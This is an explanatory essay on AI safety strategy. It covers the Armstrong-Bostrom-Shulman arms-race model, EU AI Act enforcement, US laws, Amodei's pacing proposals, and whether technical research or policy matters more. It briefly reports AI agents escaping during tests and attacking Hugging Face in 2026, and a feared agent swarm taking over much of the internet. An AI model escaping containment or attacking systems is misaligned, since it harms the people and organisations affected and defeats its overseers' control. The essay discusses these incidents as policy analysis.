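An early paper on arms races used a simple mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
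- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When µ is low, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting safety.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The teams' choices of safety level form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing its choice alone.

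In this example, two teams are as hostile as the model allows (*e* = 1), and µ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.0. The danger depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each expects to win half the time. Suppose A considers lowering its safety from 1 to 0.9. This would raise its chance of winning by 0.05 (0.1 divided by µ). But it would also create a 10% chance of disaster in the half of cases A would have won anyway, a loss of 0.05. Lowering safety gains A nothing, so both teams take full precautions, and A wins with no risk of disaster.

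If each team knows only its own capability, it does best to set its safety level at half that capability. A weak team has little to lose by taking risks, because it would rarely win otherwise. A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.5, and A still wins, but with a 20% chance of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, A knows that it is 0.6 ahead. It can win with a safety level of 0.6, because B could catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain. If A chose a higher safety level, B could overtake it and still have some chance of success. A therefore chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If B's capability were 1.5 instead of 1.0, A would be only 0.1 ahead, and the chance of disaster would be 90%.

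The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. It uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with µ still at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The equilibrium level of safety is then µ/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so lowering safety by 0.1 reduces a team's expected payoff by 0.02 rather than 0.05. The extra chance of winning is still 5 percentage points. The teams therefore keep cutting safety until winning is worth so little that further cuts wouldn't benefit them, which happens at a safety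 level of 0.4. Enmity has a similar effect, because a hostile team gains more by stopping someone else from winning.

However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and it is unlikely that all five will be weak. Making capabilities public can also help when both µ and enmity are low. With two teams and both variables at 0.5, the risk is 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

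Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that researchers could favour technologies that offer little reward for taking risks. They were more doubtful about secrecy, which may reduce the danger in their model but makes it harder for rivals to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured enmity or µ for real companies, so a result such as 42% is not a forecast. The model does show how a race can make teams accept a danger that none of them wants, even though each would lose everything in a disaster.

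The model has no government, but a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding a regulator. Without one, the race between the five hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. By a rough calculation, if a regulator made all five raise their safety from 0.4 to 0.8, that chance would fall to 20%. Each team would still win a fifth of the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.08 to 0.16. Even entirely selfish companies would therefore have a reason to support a rule that applied to everyone.

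A rule that binds only one team reduces the risk much less. If one team raises its safety to 0.8 and the other four stay at 0.4, its chance of winning falls from 20% to less than 7%, so the overall risk falls only from 60% to 57%. A country that regulates its own developers may face the same problem if its rivals don't follow.

Another commenter pointed out that a safety measure may also make a system work better, as RLHF did. Where this is true, competition encourages safety and governments have less to do.

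Unlike the model, the real race also has many rounds. Companies release one system after another and can learn from accidents well short of catastrophe, such as the break-ins of 2026. Some rivals are much more hostile than others, and teams can make agreements and inspect one another's work. Dafoe questioned whether a narrow lead is always the most dangerous case, citing a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the rivals are far apart.

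### What to publish and what to keep secret

Whether AI developers should share their work depends partly on how sharing affects races between them. In 2017, when most leading companies published much of their research, Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that the answer depends on what developers share.

Publishing code and scientific ideas lets competitors catch up. A company with a one-year lead could spend six months testing its system before release and stay ahead, but a company with a one-month lead could not. A close race also makes it harder to use any safety method that slows a system down or limits what it can do. Bostrom considered both effects important disadvantages of openness.

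He was more positive about sharing safety methods and letting outsiders examine a developer's plans and goals. Outside criticism is especially useful for safety because developers get less objective feedback on it than on capability, so they can fool themselves about it more easily. Sharing also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Companies that expect to share in those benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. In the race model, this expectation would lower enmity.

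Openness about capabilities would help governments prepare, but it would also show them when and where to step in if they wanted to take over a project. Under the race model, a company might also take more risks after learning that a rival is close behind.

The dispute now centres on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes releasing models in stages, with more openness for those that have passed stricter tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes LeCun's view that proprietary AI systems controlling what people read and see are much more dangerous than any misuse of open ones.

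Bostrom's distinction is still useful, because a company can publish its safety methods and test results without releasing the model. His analysis doesn't settle how much risk of misuse people should accept to weaken a few companies' control. That depends partly on whether they fear an accident more than a concentration of power.

### Europe's powers since August 2026

Research reduces risk through government only if officials turn its advice into law and enforce that law, and companies then behave more safely. The European Union has gone furthest in this process. Its AI Act has come into force in stages since August 2024 and covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

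All providers of such models must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, and AI that escapes human control.

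These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could force a company to comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to do so. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three kinds of action:

- It can demand documents and information.
- It can evaluate a model, using outside experts and asking for access to the source code.
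- It can order a company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to withdraw a model from the European market.

*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. But large fines do not always deter. If a company with sales of €30 billion saw a one-in-five chance of the maximum €900 million fine, its expected cost would be €180 million, and a few months' lead over a rival might be worth more than that. An order to withdraw the model could cost the company far more than the fine, so it may be the stronger threat.

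The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the Office, had found it very cooperative until then. He says it now expects companies to have their documents ready, and either to have signed its code of practice or to comply in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral have signed the code. Meta had not signed as of May, according to Christoph. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign and will question the others more closely.

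The break-ins were an early test for the AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, as complaining that Europe had responded with "silence". A Commission official said the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details, including whether the incidents had affected organisations in Europe.

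Both companies had replied by December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, it had sent only requests for information.

The Commission may not win such a case. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts some research, and the agents were being tested when they escaped. But Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act may not cover one of the most dangerous stages of development, since a capable agent can do harm before any customer uses it.

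So far, the law has made companies prepare documents and answer questions. Nobody has shown that it has changed how any of them trains or tests a model. OpenAI added monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, before the Commission asked its questions in October. The prospect of fines may have contributed, but so may embarrassment over the attack, customers' worries or the company's fear of another attack.

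Four months is early to judge a regulator. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, Europe's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under that law, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw officials demand information and publish their findings.

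Staffing may be a bigger problem than speed. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that the Commission is hiring. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a secure channel for AI companies' employees to report violations. That channel could matter a great deal, since employees may know about a dangerous, undocumented shortcut.

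### American laws, voluntary promises and talks

The other main arrangements are newer, weaker or both. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general will be able to seek fines for violations.

California and Illinois have turned to audits. An auditor can check whether a company does what it claims, which regulators can't learn from the company's own documents. But an audit needs a standard, and experts do not yet agree on what would show that a frontier model is safe. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors also have a reason to be lenient. A useful test of these laws is whether an audit ever leads a company to delay or fix a model it was ready to release.

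Other arrangements rely on cooperation. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so no regulator can punish a company for breaking it. It may still help if companies can see one another keeping their promises, but a company that falls behind its rivals will be tempted to break its own. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and funds research, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release, so its findings change what a company does only if the company chooses to act on them. Its influence is hard to measure because a company can fix a fault before release without telling the public who found it.

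The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI. The talks place no duties on developers, but they could be a step towards an agreement that does. Dafoe wrote that international cooperation often starts with informal norms, goes on to weak treaties, and ends with permanent institutions. He listed six conditions that make an agreement more likely:

1. Both sides see a strong interest in it.
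2. They already trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance means.
4. Each can check the other's compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
5. A side that keeps its word would not lose much if the other cheated.
6. Neither gains much by cheating.

In 2018 Dafoe thought AI did worse than other fields on the last four conditions. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model. He was more hopeful about the first if governments came to fear an uncontrolled race, and the break-ins have given them a reason to. He also thought China and the West got on fairly well compared with the rivals in earlier arms races, which is harder to believe now. Talks can build trust and help both sides agree on terms, but verifying compliance requires some way to inspect.

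Dafoe outlined four kinds of international body that could help. The weakest would only set safety standards. A stronger one would inspect countries and rule on violations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A third could enforce its own decisions, and the strongest would itself control the most dangerous AI development. The United States proposed something like the strongest version for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, which failed.

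Dafoe thought a standards body was almost certainly worth pursuing, and parts of one now exist. The European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to a network that is developing common ways to evaluate AI models. Christoph doesn't name China as a member, so the network can't yet provide standards for an agreement between the two leading powers.

### How policy work can backfire

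Policy work can do harm by encouraging an arms race or discrediting the subject, as Wiblin warned in 2017, and that possibility can remove most of its expected value. If a project has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. At even odds, it is zero. Failed technical research usually just wastes money, unless it also speeds up AI.

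The warning about arms races has less force than it had in 2017. Governments already know that AI brings power, and Bloomberg describes American dominance in AI as a hallmark of Donald Trump's policy. An adviser who mentions the advantages of winning therefore adds little to the pressure to race, but explaining how both sides could lose may still tell officials something new. Staying silent also carries a risk, because people with less knowledge or a commercial interest will advise governments instead.

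In most versions of the race model, teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. A transparency law that made every company publish its latest capabilities could therefore intensify the race, whereas publishing each company's safety precautions could reassure its rivals that they can be careful too without falling behind. A regulator could publish the precautions and keep the capabilities confidential, although tests of dangerous abilities often reveal both.

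Regulation can also provoke a political backlash. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States. If American officials saw safety rules as a foreign attack on their industry, they might resist similar rules at home. European officials can reduce this risk by treating companies from every country alike, but some risk will remain because most of the leading developers they regulate are American.

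Companies can turn safety arguments to their own advantage. CSET quotes an allegation that lobbyists for large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to persuade governments to require licences, partly because some of those companies would rather not compete with open-source developers. A licence requires lawyers and paperwork that a big company can easily afford but a small one may not be able to.

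A rule that benefits large companies can still be a good rule. Airline licences, for example, keep out some competitors. In the race model, fewer teams means less danger in most cases. But fewer companies would then control a technology that could bring extraordinary power, so a policy that reduces the chance of an accident may increase the chance of a dictatorship. Lawmakers can limit this problem by applying strict rules only to the most capable models and leaving small developers alone. They should also be wary when a company supports a rule that places no burden on it.

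Industry influence can weaken rules as well as tighten them. The AI Office spent its first year working with companies on the code of practice. Companies know things about their models that officials don't, so some cooperation is necessary. But officials who depend on companies for information may be slow to challenge them. Christoph thinks the first formal dialogues will show whether the Commission turns a company's promises into binding commitments or accepts vague assurances. If it accepts vague assurances, other companies will conclude that it wants to avoid a confrontation.

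### Who can take credit for a law

Researchers who worried about advanced AI asked for safety standards and outside checks years before governments adopted them, but this doesn't show that governments acted because of the research. The AI Act also covers deepfakes, copyright and unfair social scoring, which many people wanted to regulate for reasons unrelated to extinction. The release of ChatGPT and the break-ins of 2026 probably changed more officials' minds than any academic paper.

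There are some signs of influence. European law now requires the most advanced developers to address risks including loss of human control, which was a central worry of the small Oxford group in 2017. People trained in the field also take part in the debate. Christoph, for example, did research at both Bostrom's institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Stronger evidence would have to come from drafts of the laws, records of meetings and interviews with officials, which might show who proposed a particular clause and whether anyone else would have done so.

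Suppose, as an invented example, that a law would remove a twentieth of the 3.2% risk implied by Wiblin's score, and that one adviser's work raised its chance of passing by one percentage point. The adviser would have reduced the risk by 0.0016 percentage points, or about one chance in 60,000. That is roughly five times the effect Wiblin's scores implied for an average newcomer in 2017. If the law would have passed two years later anyway, and those two years accounted for a tenth of its benefit, the adviser's contribution would fall to about one chance in 600,000.

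The example also assumes that the law works. Researchers could check this by running the same safety tests before and after a law takes effect, and by comparing companies it covers with companies it doesn't. They could also look for models that a company delayed, changed or withdrew after a regulator objected. A few clear cases would be better evidence that government strategy works than a long list of new laws.

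## Choosing between the two levers

Someone choosing between technical research and government strategy needs to know which would gain more from another year of work. In 2017 Wiblin leaned towards research. Since then, one of the field's oldest research groups has turned to politics, and the head of Anthropic has called for AI to slow down so that research can catch up.

### Multiplying two probabilities

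Suppose advanced AI will be safe only if researchers find a method that works and every frontier developer adopts it. If the probability of finding a method is p, and the probability that everyone then adopts it is q, the chance of success is p × q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, that chance is 10%.

Raising q by 0.1 increases the chance of success to 15%, while raising p by 0.1 increases it only to 12%, because there would still be an 80% chance that at least one developer doesn't use the method. The gain from raising either factor is proportional to the other, so the same increase helps more if the smaller factor is raised.

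However, the same improvement may take more work on one lever than on the other. On these numbers, a percentage point of adoption raises the overall chance of success 2.5 times as much as a percentage point of research success. If it also took three times as much work to achieve, research would be the better choice. Or perhaps a year's work raises either factor by the same fraction of its current value. Increasing either p or q by a tenth of its current value brings the overall chance of success to 11%, so it wouldn't matter which is lower.

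Several companies have to make the same choice, which is one reason to think q is low. If each of five developers independently has a 72% chance of adopting the method, the chance that all five adopt it is only 19%. A law that bound all five could raise q a great deal. If the law bound only four because the fifth worked in a country without such a law, q could not rise above 72%.

### Where the formula fails

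Governments could keep people safe without any method by halting development. Suppose they have a 10% chance of stopping dangerous AI in time and keeping it stopped until everyone can build it safely. The overall chance of safety then rises from 10% to 19%. Raising the chance of a halt to 20% would bring the overall chance to 28%, a bigger gain than adding ten points to either p or q. But a worldwide halt would presumably take far more political effort than a rule about testing.

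Companies can also adopt methods without a law requiring them to, as they did with RLHF. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its safety methods and its rivals copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his account of his own company, but it describes a real way to raise q without government action. Researchers can also raise q by making a method cheaper to use.

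Some harm would remain even if p and q were both 1. The Counterfactual gives the example of Maven, a military targeting system that it says killed 120 children in Minab while doing exactly what its designers intended. A method for making AI do as it is told would not have saved them, but a rule about human oversight of strikes might have.

### Research first, or politics first

Wiblin wrote in 2017 that "ultimately the problem will require a technical solution". This is a weaker argument for technical research than it looks, because a solution's being necessary doesn't show how much one more researcher could contribute. Even if a technical solution is necessary, so is getting it adopted. The shortage of researchers he saw is a better argument because it bears on what another person could add, but policy had even fewer specialists at the time.

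MIRI has changed its strategy several times. According to its own history, it focused on building a community from about 2006 to 2012, on mathematical theory from 2013, and on engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. In 2024 it put policy and communications first, while still supporting some technical work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. They now aim to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and think nothing less will prevent disaster.

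In the two-factor formula, a very low p is a reason to do more research, because research is then the scarce factor. MIRI drew the opposite conclusion because it thought no achievable amount of research would raise p enough in time. If p stays at 0.01, even universal adoption gives only a 1% chance of success, so nearly all the hope lies in a halt. This reasoning is consistent, but it depends on extreme pessimism about research, and someone who thinks p is 0.3 has much less reason to follow MIRI.

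The Counterfactual also puts politics first but does not consider research hopeless. It proposes paying senior researchers enough to draw them away from building more capable systems. It argues that without legislation companies are free to ignore any safety method, and that politicians will not legislate until voters care. In a Yale poll from spring 2026, AI came near the bottom of a list of 30 issues, at 24%, against 84% for the cost of living. The blog proposes bringing together people who already have grievances, such as parents angry about chatbots, workers who fear for their jobs and opponents of surveillance.

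A coalition like that might win good laws about chatbots and surveillance that do little to prevent loss of control. Political spending also attracts opposition. The blog reports that a political fund backed by OpenAI has $125 million, and a campaign that frightened the industry could prompt more spending. No one is funding opposition to research on deception in language models. But a law can change what every company does at once, which a research paper rarely achieves.

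### What each person can do

The choice also depends on the skills of the people who would do the work. Wiblin thought that policy research needed strong analytical skills but seldom advanced technical ones, and that jobs in government needed more social skill. When MIRI announced its change of strategy, one reader asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge would be any good at outreach.

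These differences can easily outweigh the formula. An advantage of 2.5 times is worth 0.8 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, which allows up to 4 points for personal fit. Someone who would be three times as effective in a laboratory as in a ministry should choose the laboratory, even if adoption is the scarcer factor. Donors have no such reason to specialise, because a dollar can fund either kind of work, so they should give more weight to which factor is scarcer.

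### How people and money have been divided

In 2022 the field had about 300 people in technical work and 100 in everything else. By 2025 it had about 600 and 500, so the technical share had fallen from 75% to 55%.

That count sorts people by employer and sometimes splits an employer's staff into two groups, as with the 50 technical staff and 25 others at Britain's AI Security Institute. Not all of the 500 work on government strategy. Of these, 223 are classed as governance, 161 as non-technical research and 79 as advocacy, and the rest do work such as forecasting and supporting whistleblowers. The largest group is the 50 people at the European AI Office, who enforce a law.

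Under the logarithmic rule, one more person adds 1.2 times as much to a field of 500 as to a field of 600, a difference too small to settle the choice between them. If only governance and advocacy count as policy work, that field has about 300 people and the ratio rises to about two. Even a twofold difference is small compared with differences in personal fit.

A 2026 genealogy of the field seems to show the opposite trend. It sorts 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including new organisations, publications and grants, into broad categories of work. The share of events in "foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share in technical safety rose to about 60%.

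Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sources classify the same groups. The genealogy puts Bostrom's institute and MIRI's mathematics under foundations and strategy, but the 2025 count lists both groups as technical. The early period also contains only nine events, and the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly. In the latest period, governance accounted for 26 of the 82 events that did not involve money, more than any other line of work. Both sources therefore suggest that governance has grown quickly, even though the genealogy's technical share has risen.

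Funding is even harder to divide between the two levers. In the genealogy, governance funding rises from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. But the largest category of grants, $326 million of the $764 million total, is field-building, which covers fellowships and government programmes. It includes money for Britain's AI Security Institute, where two-thirds of the staff in the 2025 count do technical work.

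### Buying time for research

Slowing AI development needs both levers, because governments or companies have to provide the time and researchers have to use it. If each year of research has a 10% chance of producing a method that works, two years give a 19% chance and four years give 34%. A slowdown that turned two years into four would raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points without adding any researchers.

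In 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not. AI ethics specialists, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored how people were already misusing AI.

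In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any serious degree, so researchers would have had little to study. By September 2026, he thought researchers had plenty to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted developers to use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models more thoroughly.

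Two developments had changed his mind. AI was speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. "Pacing the Frontier" is also the title of an open letter by AI company employees, to which his essay links. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have.
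2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

The first step makes the others more credible, because a promise to go slowly means little if nobody outside can see what the company is doing. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

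### How much time the pauses have bought

The companies' own pauses have been short. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. In November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

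*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these measures would achieve, using a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Median delay until AI fully automates AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

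The estimates generously assume that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, and that Anthropic's shorter one would last throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland stresses that both estimates are very uncertain. He thinks the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this figure is slightly too low. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the later training run can start from better methods.

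If he is roughly right, even the law Amodei wants would need to do much more than impose a waiting period to gain the extra year or two he hopes for. Amodei's outline also includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before developing more capable models, and these could cause longer delays. A pause can also be useful even if it hardly changes the date. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

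None of this has stopped the race between AI companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay.

### Objections to pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry decide how fast to go. When Amodei proposed a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. A company in that position might benefit from a slower race because its rivals would find it harder to overtake. This is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

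Outside evaluators are supposed to supply some of that independence. Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that companies have not given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that audits and risk reports will restrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the rules.

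Others think pacing is far too weak. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

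Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, thinks the technology can bring great benefits, and believes developers can make it safe. Only the first reason depends on what China does. Thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If Amodei would, his dispute with Lifland is mainly about whether such an agreement is possible.

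The two governments that matter most responded poorly to pacing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Those restrictions could protect an American lead long enough to allow a slowdown, but they also make it harder to persuade China to join one.

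Slowing down also means more deaths from disease if AI would otherwise speed up medicine. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay would cause fewer of these deaths if it affected only the most powerful general systems rather than all AI, because work on narrower systems that help design drugs could continue.

### Short timelines and AI researchers

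An extra year of research is worth more when there is little time left. With a 10% chance of success each year, a third year adds 8.1 percentage points to the overall chance of success if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in two years. If it would otherwise arrive in twenty, a twenty-first year adds only 1.2 points, because researchers would probably have found a method by then.

Short timelines also make slow forms of preparation less useful. Someone who starts a doctorate now may finish after the most important decisions have been made, so people who already have the skills matter more in both research and government. Laws also take time, and Amodei wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If timelines were decades long, it would make more sense to train new researchers and build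 institutions that can enforce a treaty.

AI-run safety research could strengthen the case for both policy and research funding. If automated researchers raised p from 0.5 to 0.8 while q stayed at 0.2, a percentage point of adoption would be worth four times as much as a percentage point of research success, up from 2.5 times. But automated research can also absorb a great deal of money, because it needs chips rather than scarce experts, and this weakens The Counterfactual's argument that research cannot use billions of dollars.

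The larger problem is that AI also speeds up the capability research that creates the danger. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Suppose AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, because people still have to decide what to measure and whether to believe the results. Researchers who had two years to prepare would then have one, and in that year they could do only as much safety work as used to take 18 months. Lifland doubts that AI-run research would make the safety problem solvable within a year or two.

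A waiting period could shift that balance. Amodei's version would prevent a company from using its newest model to make later models more capable, but could still let it use that model for safety research. Regulators would then have to tell the two kinds of work apart. RLHF served both purposes, and companies could plausibly describe much ordinary product development as safety research.

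## How AI has been ranked against other causes

People and money that go into AI safety could instead go towards fighting malaria, factory farming or pandemics. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016, but it has stopped publishing scores, and since April 2025 it no longer investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. The size of AI's lead depends heavily on whose interests count. If only people alive today count, a rough calculation suggests that a dollar spent on AI safety in 2017 was several hundred times as good as one given to a leading health charity. With today's larger budgets, the result of the same calculation ranges from eight times better to eleven times worse.

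### Scores from 2016 to 2019

In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored ten problem areas. AI came first and health in poor countries last, and the scores implied that AI was over a thousand times as promising, according to Effective Altruism Concepts. Each two-point difference represented a factor of ten, so the gap was more than six points. The charity "recommended" AI, promoting effective altruism, and research on how to set priorities, and "sometimes recommended" the other seven areas.

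Smoking was one of the problems ranked below AI. 80,000 Hours' *Smoking in the developing world* puts the damage at about 100 million years of healthy life a year, and spending against it at $100 million to $1 billion. Governments know that tobacco taxes work, since a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4%, but tobacco companies fight them. On the rubric that Wiblin used in 2017, smoking scores 12 points for scale and 4 to 6 for neglectedness. Even if doubling the effort would end smoking, its total could not exceed 26, one point less than he gave AI.

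The 2016 and 2017 scores are not directly comparable. In February 2017 the charity started measuring solvability by doublings of resources, as *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains. It also stopped counting work that helps with a problem by accident. A cause could therefore move up or down even if nothing about the cause itself had changed.

By about 2019, AI had 26 points, biosecurity and factory farming had 23 each, and nuclear security and global health had 21 each. The five-point gap meant that AI was rated about 300 times as promising as global health. AI led biosecurity and factory farming by three points, or a factor of about 30, which the charity's own guidance treats as close to a tie.

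One disputed score could change the order of the list. *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019) objected to the 2 that 80,000 Hours gave climate change for neglectedness. Its author first proposed 6, then settled on 4 after criticism, for a total of 24. With the author's other scores unchanged, climate change would tie with AI at 26 if it scored 6 for neglectedness, rank above biosecurity if it scored 4, and rank below biosecurity if it scored 2. Staff at 80,000 Hours said they already saw a smaller overall gap between AI and climate change than the scores implied.

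The charity ranked AI above factory farming because it considered AI 100 to 1,000 times larger in scale, and about equally neglected and solvable. A forum user, OmariZi, had asked why AI ranked higher when the two problems' published ratings looked alike. Someone replying on the charity's behalf estimated a 10% risk of severe catastrophe from AI and put spending on the problem at about $100 million a year. They estimated that ending factory farming would increase the expected value of the future by 0.01–0.1%, and put spending on it at $10–100 million.

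That comparison uses a longtermist measure. If the future may be vast, the suffering of hens now in cages is a tiny part of the total value at stake, so ending factory farming scores low unless it also changes how later generations treat animals. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades would need a different measure, which might rank the causes differently.

### A list without numbers

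80,000 Hours later dropped the scores. Arden, who ran the charity's website, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the staff's views had not really been based on the calculations, and that the scores looked more precise than anyone's knowledge justified. The charity still considers scale, neglectedness and solvability, but a "point person" (Arden at the time) now decides the order, starting from the previous list and weighing the opinions of staff and outside advisers. The charity does not publish its surveys of advisers.

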